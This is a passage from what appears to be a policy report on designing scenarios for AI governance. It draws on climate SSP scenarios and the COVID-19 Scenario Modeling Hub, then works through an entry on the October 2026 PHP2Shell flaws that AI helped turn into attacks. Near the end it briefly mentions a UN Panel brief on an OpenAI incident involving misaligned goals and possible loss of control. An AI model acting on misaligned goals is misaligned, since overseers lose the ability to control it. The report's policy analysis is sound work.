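That makes 105 scenarios. SSP1 has no entry at 6.0 because it stays below that level without any policy. The zero means that no model could get from SSP3 to 2.6 W/m². Riahi and colleagues take this as a sign of high risk, not as proof that it is impossible in the real world, because a model can also fail when prices become too extreme for it to solve. In 2015 the list still included one solution for that cell.

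The teams added the row at 3.4 because policymakers were debating whether the world could still limit warming to 2°C. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 made a row for 1.5°C relevant, but that row came too late for the first set.

### One cell, step by step

The cell SSP2-4.5 combines the middle-of-the-road society with a forcing of about 4.5 W/m² in 2100. The "2" is only a label. These are the steps that fill it:

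1. Storyline authors describe a world in which incomes grow unevenly and institutions make slow progress.
2. Demographers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, project a population that peaks at 9.4 billion. Three teams of economists project national incomes, and all the energy modellers use the OECD's version.
3. Groups of five to ten experts turn the storyline into settings for the models. Fossil fuels are moderately available, for example, and tropical deforestation slows only gradually.
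4. Six teams run this world without new climate policy and get a forcing of between 6.5 and 7.3 W/m².
5. They add the policy assumptions for SSP2. Countries act separately until 2020, and then their carbon prices converge on a single global price by 2040. Emissions from land carry the same price, unless this would end deforestation or make forests expand before 2030.
6. Each team scales the carbon price until its model reaches the target. The target is really about 4.3 W/m², because that is where the original RCP4.5 ends. One simple climate model, MAGICC, calculates the forcing for every team so that the results are comparable.
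7. The scenario from IIASA's own model, MESSAGE-GLOBIOM, serves as the marker. Climate modellers can run its emissions through much larger models, and impact researchers can combine the resulting temperatures with SSP2's people and incomes.

The choice of marker can greatly change the estimated carbon price. In the cell SSP2-2.6, the marker requires an average price of about $10 per tonne of CO₂ over the century, discounted at 5% a year, while prices across all six models range from $10 to $110. Riahi and colleagues say that markers are not central estimates, and this one is at the bottom of the range. That range is much wider than the difference between markers for different societies at the same forcing, which run from about $9 in SSP1 to $25 in SSP5. A finance ministry that looked only at the markers would conclude that the kind of society matters most, and would miss most of the uncertainty.

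Each society's marker also comes from a different model, so comparing markers mixes differences between societies with differences between models. For example, the model behind the SSP5 marker does not allow climate policy to expand forests. If the SSP1 marker shows more new forest than the SSP5 marker, the difference may come entirely from the models.

### Who waited for whom

Four groups shared the work, and the new order shortened some of the waits between them but not all.

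| Who hands over | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-economy modellers | The four RCPs | Climate modellers | 2011, five years after the start |
| Climate modellers | Projections of temperature and rainfall | Impact researchers | By 2013, in time for the IPCC's fifth assessment |
| Storyline authors, demographers and economists | The five societies | Energy-economy modellers | Drafts in 2012, detailed instructions by 2015 |
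| Energy-economy modellers | Complete SSP scenarios | Climate modellers and impact researchers | 2016, ten years after the start |

Climate modellers gained most, because they did not have to wait for agreement on what the world would look like in 2100. Impact researchers had new climate projections by 2013 but no finished social scenarios to match them until 2016, and climate projections based on the SSPs did not reach an IPCC assessment until 2021.

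van Vuuren and Carter (2014), in *Climate and socio-economic scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, offered a stopgap by matching the old SRES worlds to pairs of new pathways. They put A2, the world of self-reliant regions, at RCP8.5 and SSP3. When the energy modellers finished, none of their SSP3 scenarios went above 8.0 W/m², so the suggested cell turned out to be empty. That is the price of working in parallel. People have to use the parts before anyone knows whether they fit together.

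### The database at IIASA

IIASA hosts the *SSP Database* (2013) of the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), an association of research groups that build integrated assessment models. The database is for scientists, policy analysts and decision-makers.

A record in the teams' common format is one number with its labels: the model, scenario, region, variable, unit and year. One record might give the world's CO₂ emissions in 2050, in millions of tonnes a year, from MESSAGE-GLOBIOM's run of SSP2-4.5. Others cover population, economic output, energy, land use and greenhouse gas concentrations. Because every team uses the same labels, a researcher can put six models on one chart without contacting each institute. IIASA also lets users filter the collection to only the markers.

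The database contains each model's own emissions figures. The teams start from different inventories of past emissions, so their figures can differ even for the first year of their scenarios. They adjusted their emissions to common starting values only to calculate forcing. IIASA's *SSP Model Documentation* describes the models and inventories so that users can trace such differences.

Anyone can use the data, but contributing takes a large model. The first teams volunteered, and Riahi and colleagues set only one condition for entry, the ability to report emissions and land use, though it was hard to meet in practice. IIASA's later databases for IPCC reports also vet what teams submit. The six teams came from institutes in Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and none came from a developing country. IIASA hosts the data, runs one of the models and supplied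 the population figures that all six teams used.

### What carries over to AI

The shared format is the easiest part to adapt for AI scenarios because nothing about it is specific to climate. With a format like this, the OECD and the British Government Office for Science would have had to define what they meant by a "month".

The split between technical and social assumptions also applies to AI scenarios. In a matrix, the British scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would share a row, and analysts could add a column in which only adoption changes. Policy would be a separate layer, as in the climate matrix, and modellers should not choose policies to make one column look worse.

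However, AI has no agreed quantity to put on the other axis. A given amount of forcing warms the planet about equally whichever society emitted the gases. METR's time horizon is perhaps the nearest equivalent to forcing, but even with an agreed success rate, two systems with the same horizon can differ in price, reliability and who is allowed to use them, all of which affect jobs and security. Computing power is easier to measure but is a poor guide to capability, because developers learn to build better models with the same amount.

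With AI, the two halves of the matrix also influence each other more quickly than they do with climate. Riahi and colleagues ignored the effect of climate change on the economy, as most such studies did, and that may be tolerable over a few decades. But this year's AI revenue pays for next year's training, and AI systems already do part of the research, so a society that adopts AI quickly would soon move to a different row. Any AI matrix would need a rule for this, or its users would be comparing cells that no society could stay in.

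The IPCC warned in 2000 that the modelling tools behind its scenarios were less suitable for developments over a decade or less, which is the whole period that most AI scenarios cover. Climate researchers could also work slowly, because emissions in the SRES scenarios diverged most after 2050. They took 16 months to go from the 2015 instructions to published results. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of AI agents would grow more than twentyfold in that period. For AI, the distinction between basic and extended pathways may be the most useful part of the climate design, because a panel could publish a basic version within months and let ministries add the detail they need.

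## How were scenarios used in the COVID-19 pandemic?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gave the same scenarios to several independent teams, combined their projections and sent the results to health officials. The American epidemiologists who ran it took about five weeks to get from a plan for scenarios to a finished set, and they produced a new set every two to three months. Climate researchers needed ten years to get from a plan for new scenarios to a finished set. The hub is the best precedent for AI scenarios that have to keep pace with events. Researchers could also check its projections within months, whereas they must wait decades to check climate projections for 2100.

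Many teams modelled the first wave of the pandemic, but they examined different interventions under different assumptions. Governments therefore decided on lockdowns without combined evidence from modellers, as Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023) recount in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*. In April 2020 researchers started a Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts for the next one to four weeks. That was too short for planning a vaccination campaign, but even with the best models it is hard to forecast a new infection more than three or four weeks ahead because policy and behaviour change, as the Scenario Modeling Hub (2024) explains. In December 2020, with the first vaccines about to arrive, five teams instead began to project six months ahead under stated assumptions.

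### How a round worked

A coordinating group of 8 to 15 researchers drafted each set of scenarios with public health officials, mainly from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They usually picked two factors, such as vaccine uptake and the spread of a new variant, and combined a high and a low level of each to make four scenarios. The modelling teams commented on the drafts, because teams that interpreted an instruction differently would seem to disagree about the epidemic.

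Each team then ran its own model and submitted weekly projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Each projection was a probability distribution described at 23 points. The teams then met to compare results and could correct misunderstandings before the final version. Working alone first made groupthink less likely. The hub accepted any team that followed the scenarios and the format, and four to nine teams took part in each of the first 16 rounds.

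The coordinators combined the projections into an ensemble, a single distribution that draws on all the models. The method matters when teams disagree. Suppose one team expects 8,000 to 12,000 admissions in a week and another expects 45,000 to 55,000 (invented numbers). Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 26,500 to 33,500, which neither team believes. After the first few rounds, the hub averaged probabilities instead, using the linear opinion pool:

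$$F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(x)$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is team $i$'s probability that admissions will be $x$ or lower. For these two teams the result is a range of roughly 8,000 to 55,000, with hardly any probability in the middle. The hub often also trimmed the pool by leaving out the highest and lowest probability at each $x$, so that one outlying model could not widen the range.

When Omicron arrived, the hub worked much faster than its usual five weeks. It published one set of projections on 31 December 2021 and a revised set 11 days later.

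### Round 9: vaccines for younger children

In September 2021, the committee that advises CDC on vaccines was preparing to consider whether children aged 5 to 11 should be vaccinated. The hub devoted its ninth round to the question, and nine teams projected the epidemic up to March 2022. Borchering, Mullany and colleagues (2022) describe the round in *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children*.

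The organisers combined one policy choice with one uncertainty to make four scenarios. In A and C, vaccination of these children starts on 1 November, and in B and D they are not vaccinated. In C and D, a variant 50% more transmissible than the existing ones makes up 1% of circulating viruses by 15 November. In A and B, no new variant appears.

The teams also all assumed that vaccine uptake among younger children would follow each state's record for 12- to 17-year-olds. They assumed that vaccines would protect younger children as well as they protected older people, and would work as well against the new variant as against Delta, the dominant strain at the time. The organisers left out boosters to keep the focus on children. Each team made its own assumptions about school terms, masks and fading immunity.

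| Averted by vaccinating children, in all age groups | No new variant (A compared with B) | New variant (C compared with D) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 430,000 (7.2%) | 860,000 (10.1%) |
| Hospital admissions | 47,000 (8.7%) | 93,000 (11.8%) |
| Deaths | 9.2% | 12.3% |

Vaccination averts cases and admissions with or without a new variant, but roughly twice as many with one. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Without a new variant, the 95% confidence interval for the change in deaths runs from a 20% reduction to a 2% increase. According to Loo and colleagues, the committee used the results as evidence when it recommended the vaccine on 2 November.

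The epidemic soon departed from all four scenarios. Cases began to rise in November while the ensemble's median projection was still falling, but cases stayed largely within its uncertainty range until early December. By 25 December, 15 weeks into the projection period, Omicron was the dominant variant in the United States. The organisers had correctly included a new variant, but they had assumed that vaccines would work as well as before, whereas Omicron could infect many people who already had immunity.

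The committee relied on the difference between two scenarios, which was 860,000 cases averted by vaccination. Researchers can compare a projected total with the real one, but nobody can check this difference because at most one of the scenarios could happen.

### Scoring scenarios that did not quite happen

A projection may be inaccurate because the scenario's assumptions were wrong or because the model was. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two sources of error in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They covered the 14 rounds of projections that the hub released between February 2021 and November 2022, with contributions from 13 teams.

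They first checked whether the assumptions had bracketed reality, for example whether true vaccine uptake fell between the high and low levels in the scenarios. They could check 19 of the 28 axes (the factors that the organisers varied), and 14 of these bracketed the truth. They lacked data for most of the other nine, such as how well people kept to distancing rules. Some of the 14 were easy to get right. Round 9 bracketed vaccine uptake in every week, but its low level for children was zero, so true uptake could not have fallen below it.

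Howerton and colleagues judged the models only on the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions were closest to what happened. They dropped every week after an unexpected variant passed 50% of infections nationally, which removed 20% of the projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario with the most accurate assumptions, or two when the data could not show which was more accurate. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

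They scored these projections on how wide their intervals were and how badly they missed. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval, and a lower score is better. A 95% interval of 20,000 to 40,000 admissions scores 20,000 if the real number is 35,000, and 220,000 if it is 45,000. Vague projections therefore lose points, but confident mistakes lose many more. The full score, the weighted interval score, combines 11 such intervals with the median and gives less weight to the wide ones.

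The ensemble came first in 19 of 42 comparisons (three outcomes in each of 14 rounds) and in the top three in 39. No single model came first as often. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the real number of hospital admissions only 80% of the time, but the median for single models was 42%. Officials had not always seen this ensemble, because Howerton and colleagues applied the trimmed pool to every round, while the hub had originally highlighted a different combination in about half of them.

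They also compared the ensemble with simpler alternatives, including a naive baseline in which numbers stay at their latest level. The ensemble scored 39% better than the baseline for admissions and 58% better for deaths. It scored 41% worse for admissions than the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts. That comparison is unfair to both sides, because the forecasters had fresher data for most weeks, while Howerton and colleagues chose the best scenarios with hindsight. In any case, an official planning in September for January could not have had a four-week forecast for January.

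The ensemble was poor at anticipating upturns, which is when hospitals most need warning. When numbers were rising, its median projected an increase only 24% of the time.

A new variant invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds. These unexpected variants became dominant an average of 22 weeks into the projection period, with a median of 16 weeks, and the delay before publication shortened the useful time further. Rounds 6 and 7 had the worst scores of any period, even though their assumptions bracketed Delta's transmissibility. This was probably partly because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people changed their behaviour. The two rounds still gave officials a useful warning that a new wave was likely. The first Omicron rounds, for which the organisers had early data from South Africa, went much better, and the ensemble beat even the four-week forecasts for cases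 and admissions.

### Choosing scenarios for a decision

Several of the hub's organisers later concluded that they should have stated the purpose of each round more clearly. In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) treat a set of scenarios like an experiment, which needs a question before it needs treatments. They distinguish six purposes and sort the hub's first 17 rounds by them:

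| Purpose | What the scenarios vary | Question | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision making | Policies | Which policy works best? | 3 |
| Value of information | A policy and an uncertainty | Would the best policy change if the facts were different? | 6 |
| Situational awareness | Uncertainties | What range of outcomes should people prepare for? | 6 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Uncertainties | Which unknown matters most? | 1 |
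| Horizon scanning | Uncertainties, at extreme values | What might take people by surprise? | 1 |
| Forecasting | Uncertainties, with probabilities | What is likely to happen? | 0 |

Which scenarios to compare depends on the purpose, as the hub's Round 18 shows. Loo, Jung and colleagues (2025) report in *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* that the teams projected 931,000 hospital admissions over a year in the worst scenario and 550,000 in the best. A hospital manager could use that range to plan beds. It would mislead a vaccine committee, because the two scenarios differ both in vaccination and in how quickly the virus escapes immunity. If the virus escapes immunity quickly in both cases, recommending the vaccine to everyone instead of no one averts about 104,000 admissions. Recommending it to everyone rather than only to high-risk groups averts 28,000, which was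 the most relevant figure for a committee choosing between those two policies.

Whether a factor counts as a policy or an uncertainty depends on who is using the scenarios and when. CDC could decide how strongly to recommend vaccination, but a hospital could only wait to see how many people got vaccinated. Runge and colleagues class vaccination and distancing as decisions in the first four rounds but as uncertainties in Round 5, because by May 2021 health agencies seemed resigned to people's choices.

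None of the uncertainties tested in the six value-of-information rounds changed which policy came out best. Runge and colleagues note that this may be reassuring, or it may mean that the organisers tested the wrong uncertainties. Round 9 gives some support to the second reading. Its variant spread faster but was just as vulnerable to the vaccine, so vaccination was unlikely to look worse in the scenarios with that variant. A variant that escaped the vaccine would have been a harder test of the policy ranking.

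Four scenarios are also very few. In Round 2, the organisers put two kinds of social restriction and the supply of vaccine on a single axis, with an optimistic and a pessimistic setting. That reduced eight combinations to two, but nobody could then tell how much each measure contributed. The British government's AI scenarios have the same weakness, since five scores change at once between the two middle scenarios. Runge and colleagues advise picking the few factors that matter most to the question, and suggest choosing ones that someone will be able to measure later.

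### The European hub, and both hubs since 2025

In March 2022, European researchers launched a hub modelled on the American one. Nine teams took part that year and covered 32 countries, according to *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) has run a hub called RespiCompass since 2024. It works in yearly cycles, which suits seasonal illnesses better than emergencies.

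In their first round, the RespiCompass teams projected that flu consultations among people over 65 would be 36% higher in the winter and spring of 2024–25 than a year earlier, with a range from 2% lower to 92% higher. They projected the effect of vaccination far more precisely, estimating that raising coverage by 10% would cut consultations by 6% to 7%. Part of that precision probably comes from assumptions all the teams shared, but the result fits the American experience that scenarios are better for comparing policies than for predicting totals.

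Data were a bigger problem in Europe. ECDC measured flu by visits to doctors and COVID-19 by hospital admissions, because those were the figures it could get, so it could not add the two together. It also warned against comparing countries, because their surveillance systems differ. For 2025–26 it turned to RSV, a virus dangerous to infants. According to ECDC's *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)*, teams compared two ways of protecting newborns with having no universal programme.

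The American hub was also still running, and eight teams made projections for April 2025 to April 2026 in its nineteenth COVID-19 round. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that vaccinating only high-risk people would avert 90,000 hospital admissions and that including everyone eligible would avert another 26,000. A sister hub for RSV fixed its scenarios on 31 October 2025 and asked for projections 11 days later.

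CDC uses the hubs' results in its seasonal outlooks and also runs its own scenarios. For winter 2025–26 it had two, one with a new variant that partly escapes immunity and one without. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that they put the peak within about a week of the actual date but made it too high. CDC used the same pair of assumptions for summer 2026. It publishes forecasts separately. On 2 December 2026, for example, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a likely range of 14,200 to 53,300 flu admissions for the week ending 19 December, without assuming a particular scenario.

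### What an AI hub could measure

A similar hub for AI would be fast enough to be useful. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon of AI agents grows by about 25% in five weeks, which is tolerable for scenarios meant to last several months. Anyone setting up a new hub can also use the hubverse, a software package that epidemiologists made from their hubs' shared tools.

Deciding what the teams should project is harder. Weekly hospital admissions suited the COVID-19 hub because hospitals counted them often, in much the same way, and independently of the modelling teams. Even so, keeping the data usable took constant work. Home testing made case numbers unreliable from early 2022, and the hub stopped projecting cases after its data source closed in March 2023. During a pause in reporting from May to November 2024, fewer than three-quarters of American hospitals submitted figures. A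 summer wave came in those months, which the Round 18 teams had largely failed to project, and the researchers had to reconstruct it from deaths and state records.

METR's time horizon is the nearest equivalent for AI capabilities. Independent evaluators measure it, and modellers could project it under different assumptions about chips or research. But each new figure depends on the release of a new model, so there are few data points, and METR has had to move to harder tasks as models improved. An AI hub would need to use old and new tasks together for a while, or a change in the test could look like a change in AI. The horizon also doesn't measure how AI's capabilities affect people.

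Employment in exposed occupations, such as call-centre work, is closer to what ministers care about. Many governments already publish job figures every month or quarter, so teams could project these figures for each scenario and compare the projections with the outcome. However, job losses are hard to attribute to AI, because there is no test for whether AI caused a redundancy as there is for whether a hospital patient has the virus. The share of firms that use AI for a given task avoids this problem, as long as a statistical office keeps asking the same question. Electricity use and chip sales are also measurable, but they are inputs to AI, so they are better for defining scenarios than for judging outcomes.

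Counts of AI incidents would be a poor target at present. They depend on what developers detect and disclose, so a new reporting law could double the count even as the systems became safer. A regulator might get a usable series by defining one narrow type of incident and requiring every large developer to report it. Severe loss of control can't be a target because there is no series of past events to score a model against. Scenarios about it belong in horizon scanning, where they are useful for the preparations they prompt.

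An AI hub would also need enough teams. With only three, trimming would remove the highest and lowest probability at each point and leave just the middle one, and ECDC warns that trimming can give biased results when few models take part. The teams must also be reasonably independent, whereas the existing AI scenario sets share advisers and data. Labour economics may be the best place to start, because its researchers already disagree about how jobs will respond to the same AI progress. A first round could use four scenarios, combining a retraining subsidy (offered or not) with the doubling time of METR's time horizon (four or seven months), and ask each team to project monthly employment in a few occupations.

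## What should an AI scenario library contain?

A library that many governments can use needs a small core of pathway scenarios and a larger, changing set of event scenarios that take place within them. Every entry should follow the same format. The British *AI Scenarios 2030* is the closest existing model, but it lacks some things planners need, including measurable signs that a scenario is coming true.

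### What the pathways should cover

Each pathway should describe capability, access, security, adoption, labour and international relations, which are roughly the six critical uncertainties of the British set. Officials depend on different ones, since a regulator has to know what AI can do unsupervised and a trade ministry has to know who sells it and to whom. Adoption and labour should stay separate because firms can use AI heavily without cutting jobs. The Government Office for Science treated them as one uncertainty in its first set and split them after reviewers objected. If a pathway leaves out one of the six, users will fill the gap with their own assumptions and won't notice that these differ.

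Every pathway should include benefits, rather than leaving them to a separate optimistic one. Otherwise users will divide the library into hopeful and fearful pathways, and a minister who wants to restrict a system will not see what benefits would be lost. A model that helps a criminal may also help a nurse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that front-line health workers in poorer areas already provide better care with AI tools adapted to local languages. A planner should be able to see how a safety rule that delays new models by a year would affect these workers' clinics.

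The library needs scenarios of slow AI progress as well as fast. A finance ministry that expects AI to pay for future pensions is most exposed if AI disappoints. In Slow Burn, for example, the market correction ruins many start-ups and reduces business investment. The Government Office for Science adds that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough, so a slow scenario should not end with institutions no longer preparing. It should also start from what AI can do now, which rules out most descriptions of a plateau from 2025.

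The largest addition would be the effects on countries that do not build frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. According to the Panel's July report, the United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. Most countries cannot assess the leading models. For them, access may matter more than capability. In the British scenario Take-Off, the American government uses the best systems first, its Five Eyes allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. A government outside that alliance would want to know what it could still buy, whether the supplier could cut it off, and which systems its rivals had in the meantime.

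### Events inside pathways

The Government Office for Science suggests testing plans against three kinds of shock: a policy that fails, a trend that stops, and an unexpected event. The unexpected event can be welcome, as in its example of every country supporting the same industry safety standards. But these prompts are only a sentence or two long, and officials who want to rehearse a response need a full entry that sets out the sequence of events and what each participant knows at the time.

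They also need to know which pathway the event belongs to. Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in widely used software. In Slow Burn, defenders use AI to find and fix such flaws quickly, so the main task is to distribute the repair. In Open Frontier, attackers are generally ahead, and officials may have to decide which services to disconnect before a repair exists. In Transformation Economy, payment systems depend on AI, so the same flaw could stop people buying food. An event entry should therefore list the pathways it fits and describe what changes between them. One version should always be set in the present, so that an emergency team can rehearse it with the staff and legal powers it has.

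### The fields of an entry

Each British scenario has a summary, a chart of scores, a narrative and an outlook to 2040. This shared format makes the scenarios easy to compare, but a planner needs more fields to act on them.

| Field | What it contains | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | What happens, in what order and to whom | Whether the scenario matters to an official's work |
| Assumptions with values | Numbers with units and dates, or yes-or-no conditions | Whether two ministries can combine their results |
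| Causal steps | Each link between the starting point and the outcome | Where to intervene |
| Evidence and its strength | For each step, whether it has happened, has occurred only in tests or rests on argument | How much to spend before better evidence arrives |
| Policies assumed | Laws and agreements already in force | Which policies the entry can test |
| Regional effects | Consequences for different kinds of country | Whether to use the entry as it is or adapt it |
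| Indicators with thresholds | What to measure, and the value that should prompt action | When to start or stop a response |
| Expert disagreement | The competing views and what would settle them | Whether to act now or pay for research first |
| Authors and interests | Who wrote, reviewed and paid for the entry, and what they stand to gain | How far to trust it and whom else to ask |
| Version and expiry date | What changed, and the last day to use the entry without a review | Whether plans based on it need checking |

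The library should grade the evidence for each step of a scenario separately, because a single grade for the whole scenario hides which step has the weakest evidence. In a five-step scenario, four steps may have already happened while nobody has seen the fifth. Officials should know which step has not been seen, because a small study of it may be more useful than a large study of the others.

Indicators are the biggest gap in the British set. The Government Office for Science tells readers to ask what they would need to measure to know whether a scenario was approaching, but leaves the answer to them. If the thirteen departments and agencies that took part in its workshops each choose their own measure, one may declare that the Open Frontier scenario has arrived while another sees no sign of it.

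The field for disagreement would improve on the UN Panel's practice. The Panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but its July report includes only a general notice that members need not endorse every point, so readers cannot tell who disagreed with what.

A scenario library should name its outside reviewers and their employers, as the Government Office for Science does, and say which parts each reviewer commented on. The Office's reviewers include people from Google DeepMind and IBM. People at such companies know things that others don't, so their views on next year's capabilities are valuable. But their employers have an interest in how AI is regulated, so their views on whether regulation would slow growth should be checked against another source.

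### A worked entry: the PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in it that seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). In 2026, a team at the security group Calif used AI to develop working attacks. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in identifying the problem.

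The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws that, under the right conditions, let a stranger run code on someone else's server. Researchers reported the flaws to the foundation, which supports the PHP language. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus then delayed work on one flaw for months. When the flaws' identifiers leaked, the project brought its fixes forward to 21 October. Several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026).

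Operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took their sites offline on the day of the release. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026), named after the pair of flaws, points out that this was a precaution and does not show that anyone had broken in. By 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from 70 countries. The confirmed successes, however, were on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Nobody had reported mass exploitation.

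In the table, the middle column contains only what happened, and the right-hand column is invented.

| Step | October 2026 | Supposed worse version |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes an old bug usable | Researchers develop an attack and report it | Criminals develop one at the same time |
| Word gets out early | The identifiers leak, and the project releases its repairs early | The repairs need ten more days |
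| Operators respond | Many take sites offline briefly | Some stay offline for ten days, and others never hear the warning |
| Attackers try | Many attempts, with confirmed successes only on decoys | The attack works on ordinary public servers |
| Repairs spread | More critical repairs follow in November | The first repair is incomplete, and attackers return |

The rest of the entry could look like this, with invented values for the worse version:

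- Narrative: On day 1 the identifiers leak. By day 3, criminals have a reliable attack. Large organisations disconnect their sites, but many small hospitals and councils have nobody on duty who can do so. Attackers copy patient records and block appointment systems. A repair arrives on day 11, and a week later attackers find a way around it.
- Assumptions: A country has 2,000 public-service websites, and 70% of them use PHP. Operators repair or disconnect half of these in time. The attack succeeds on 10% of the rest.
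- Evidence: The first three steps resemble events that happened. Success on ordinary servers is the weakest step. The security company Trail of Bits has an attack that its chief executive describes as reliable on standard systems, but has not released it.
- Policies assumed: Researchers report flaws voluntarily. National agencies can advise operators to install repairs, as American agencies did in October, but cannot order them to.
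- Regional effects: Countries with few specialists repair their servers later. Disconnecting a site does less damage where people can still use a public office or a telephone.
- Indicators: Two independent laboratories confirm 50 break-ins in a day on servers that are not decoys, or 30% of public-service sites remain unprotected after 48 hours. Either should prompt an emergency meeting.
- Disagreement: Experts differ on whether precautions prevented mass attacks in October, and on whether AI or poor maintenance was the main cause.
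- Authors and interests: An independent panel's drafting group writes the entry. OpenAI sells a model that helped to find the flaws, security companies sell protection, and the PHP Foundation is seeking sponsors.
- Version and expiry: Version 1.1, from 19 November 2026, with a review due by 30 April 2027.

The number of sites that attackers take over is

$$C = N\,s\,(1-p)\,q,$$

where $N$ is the number of public-service websites, $s$ is the share that use PHP, $p$ is the share of those that operators protect in time and $q$ is the attack's success rate on the others. The assumptions above give $2{,}000 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 70$ sites. If operators protect 80% in time, the figure falls to 28. In a country that protects only 20%, it rises to 112. These are projections, and any government can replace the values with its own. The formula treats all sites alike, so a ministry would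 still have to check whether the 28 include its largest hospital.

A poorly chosen indicator can cause a false alarm. Attempts were still increasing on 26 October, when the laboratory counted more than 5,100 in one hour, yet mass exploitation had not followed. A threshold based on attempts would have set off an alarm without good reason. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media UK that many attempts, one working attack on a particular server and a mass event are three different things, but he still advised everyone to install the repairs. A low threshold can suit a response that causes little disruption, such as repairing a server, while a more disruptive response, such as closing a benefits website, needs a higher one.

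An earlier warning might come from the people who maintain the software. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, who judge a report only after one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. If AI multiplies the reports and the group does not grow, the queue will lengthen. The age of the oldest unresolved critical report would be a useful indicator for the whole pathway, though publishing it for a single project could show attackers where to look.

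The disagreement over October is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened if operators had left their sites online. Whittaker thinks the response largely averted a wave of attacks. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the profession had overreacted. An overreaction would justify fewer shutdowns next time, but a near miss would justify faster ones.

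The dispute about causes also matters for policy. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did, which supports giving defenders early access to new models. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) puts more weight on long-neglected maintenance, which supports paying maintainers. Both explanations can be true, and paying maintainers looks sensible under either.

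The version field would have been useful almost immediately. On 23 October, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, but they withdrew the claim two days later. An entry written on the 24th would have contained a false precedent. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical fixes, one of which corrected an incomplete earlier fix. Any plan that assumed no more fixes would be needed after the October release then had to be reviewed.

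### Facts, suppositions and framing

The UN Panel's September brief on the OpenAI incident is a precedent for separating the two columns. The Panel refused to treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. The PHP entry needs the same care because the lack of reported mass attacks by late October is weak evidence that ordinary servers were safe. Victims may not have noticed attacks or may not have reported them.

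Separating fact from supposition does not make an entry neutral. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel chose this incident over others and explained it mainly as a fault in the model when it should have focused on the company's oversight. The charge is partly unfair, because the Panel did acknowledge that the immediate lesson was about the neglect of basic cybersecurity. But it called misaligned goals the more serious concern, and readers will probably remember that. An entry that set out each causal step separately would include both explanations. A government could then compare company liability with new training requirements by seeing which step each would interrupt.

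### What to keep out of public view

The PHP entry contains nothing about how the attack works, and none of its decisions requires that knowledge. This suggests that entries should omit any sensitive detail that would not change what a planner does. Trail of Bits announced that a reliable attack existed but withheld the attack itself, which gave officials the fact they needed to set priorities. The rule should be stricter for biological risks, where an entry can start from the release of an agent without discussing how anyone made it.

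Some details fail the test because planners do need them. They might include the location of the decoy servers behind an indicator, which attackers would avoid if they knew it, or the hours when an emergency team is short of staff. These details could go in a restricted annex, but if every UN member state had access, so would governments that run cyberattacks. The annex could also leak, as the PHP identifiers did. Those were little more than labels, but their leak was enough to force an early release. Most such details concern a single country, so each government could keep its own annex and the shared one could remain very small.

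Secrecy also weakens the library. Outside scientists cannot correct material they are not allowed to read, and countries without security clearances, which have the least expertise of their own, would get a less complete library. The public entry should therefore be usable without the annex, with a note on what kind of information is missing and who checked it. Withheld details should also have a review date. The PHP project published technical information alongside its repairs, because by then operators needed it to protect themselves.

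### Few scenarios or many, global or local

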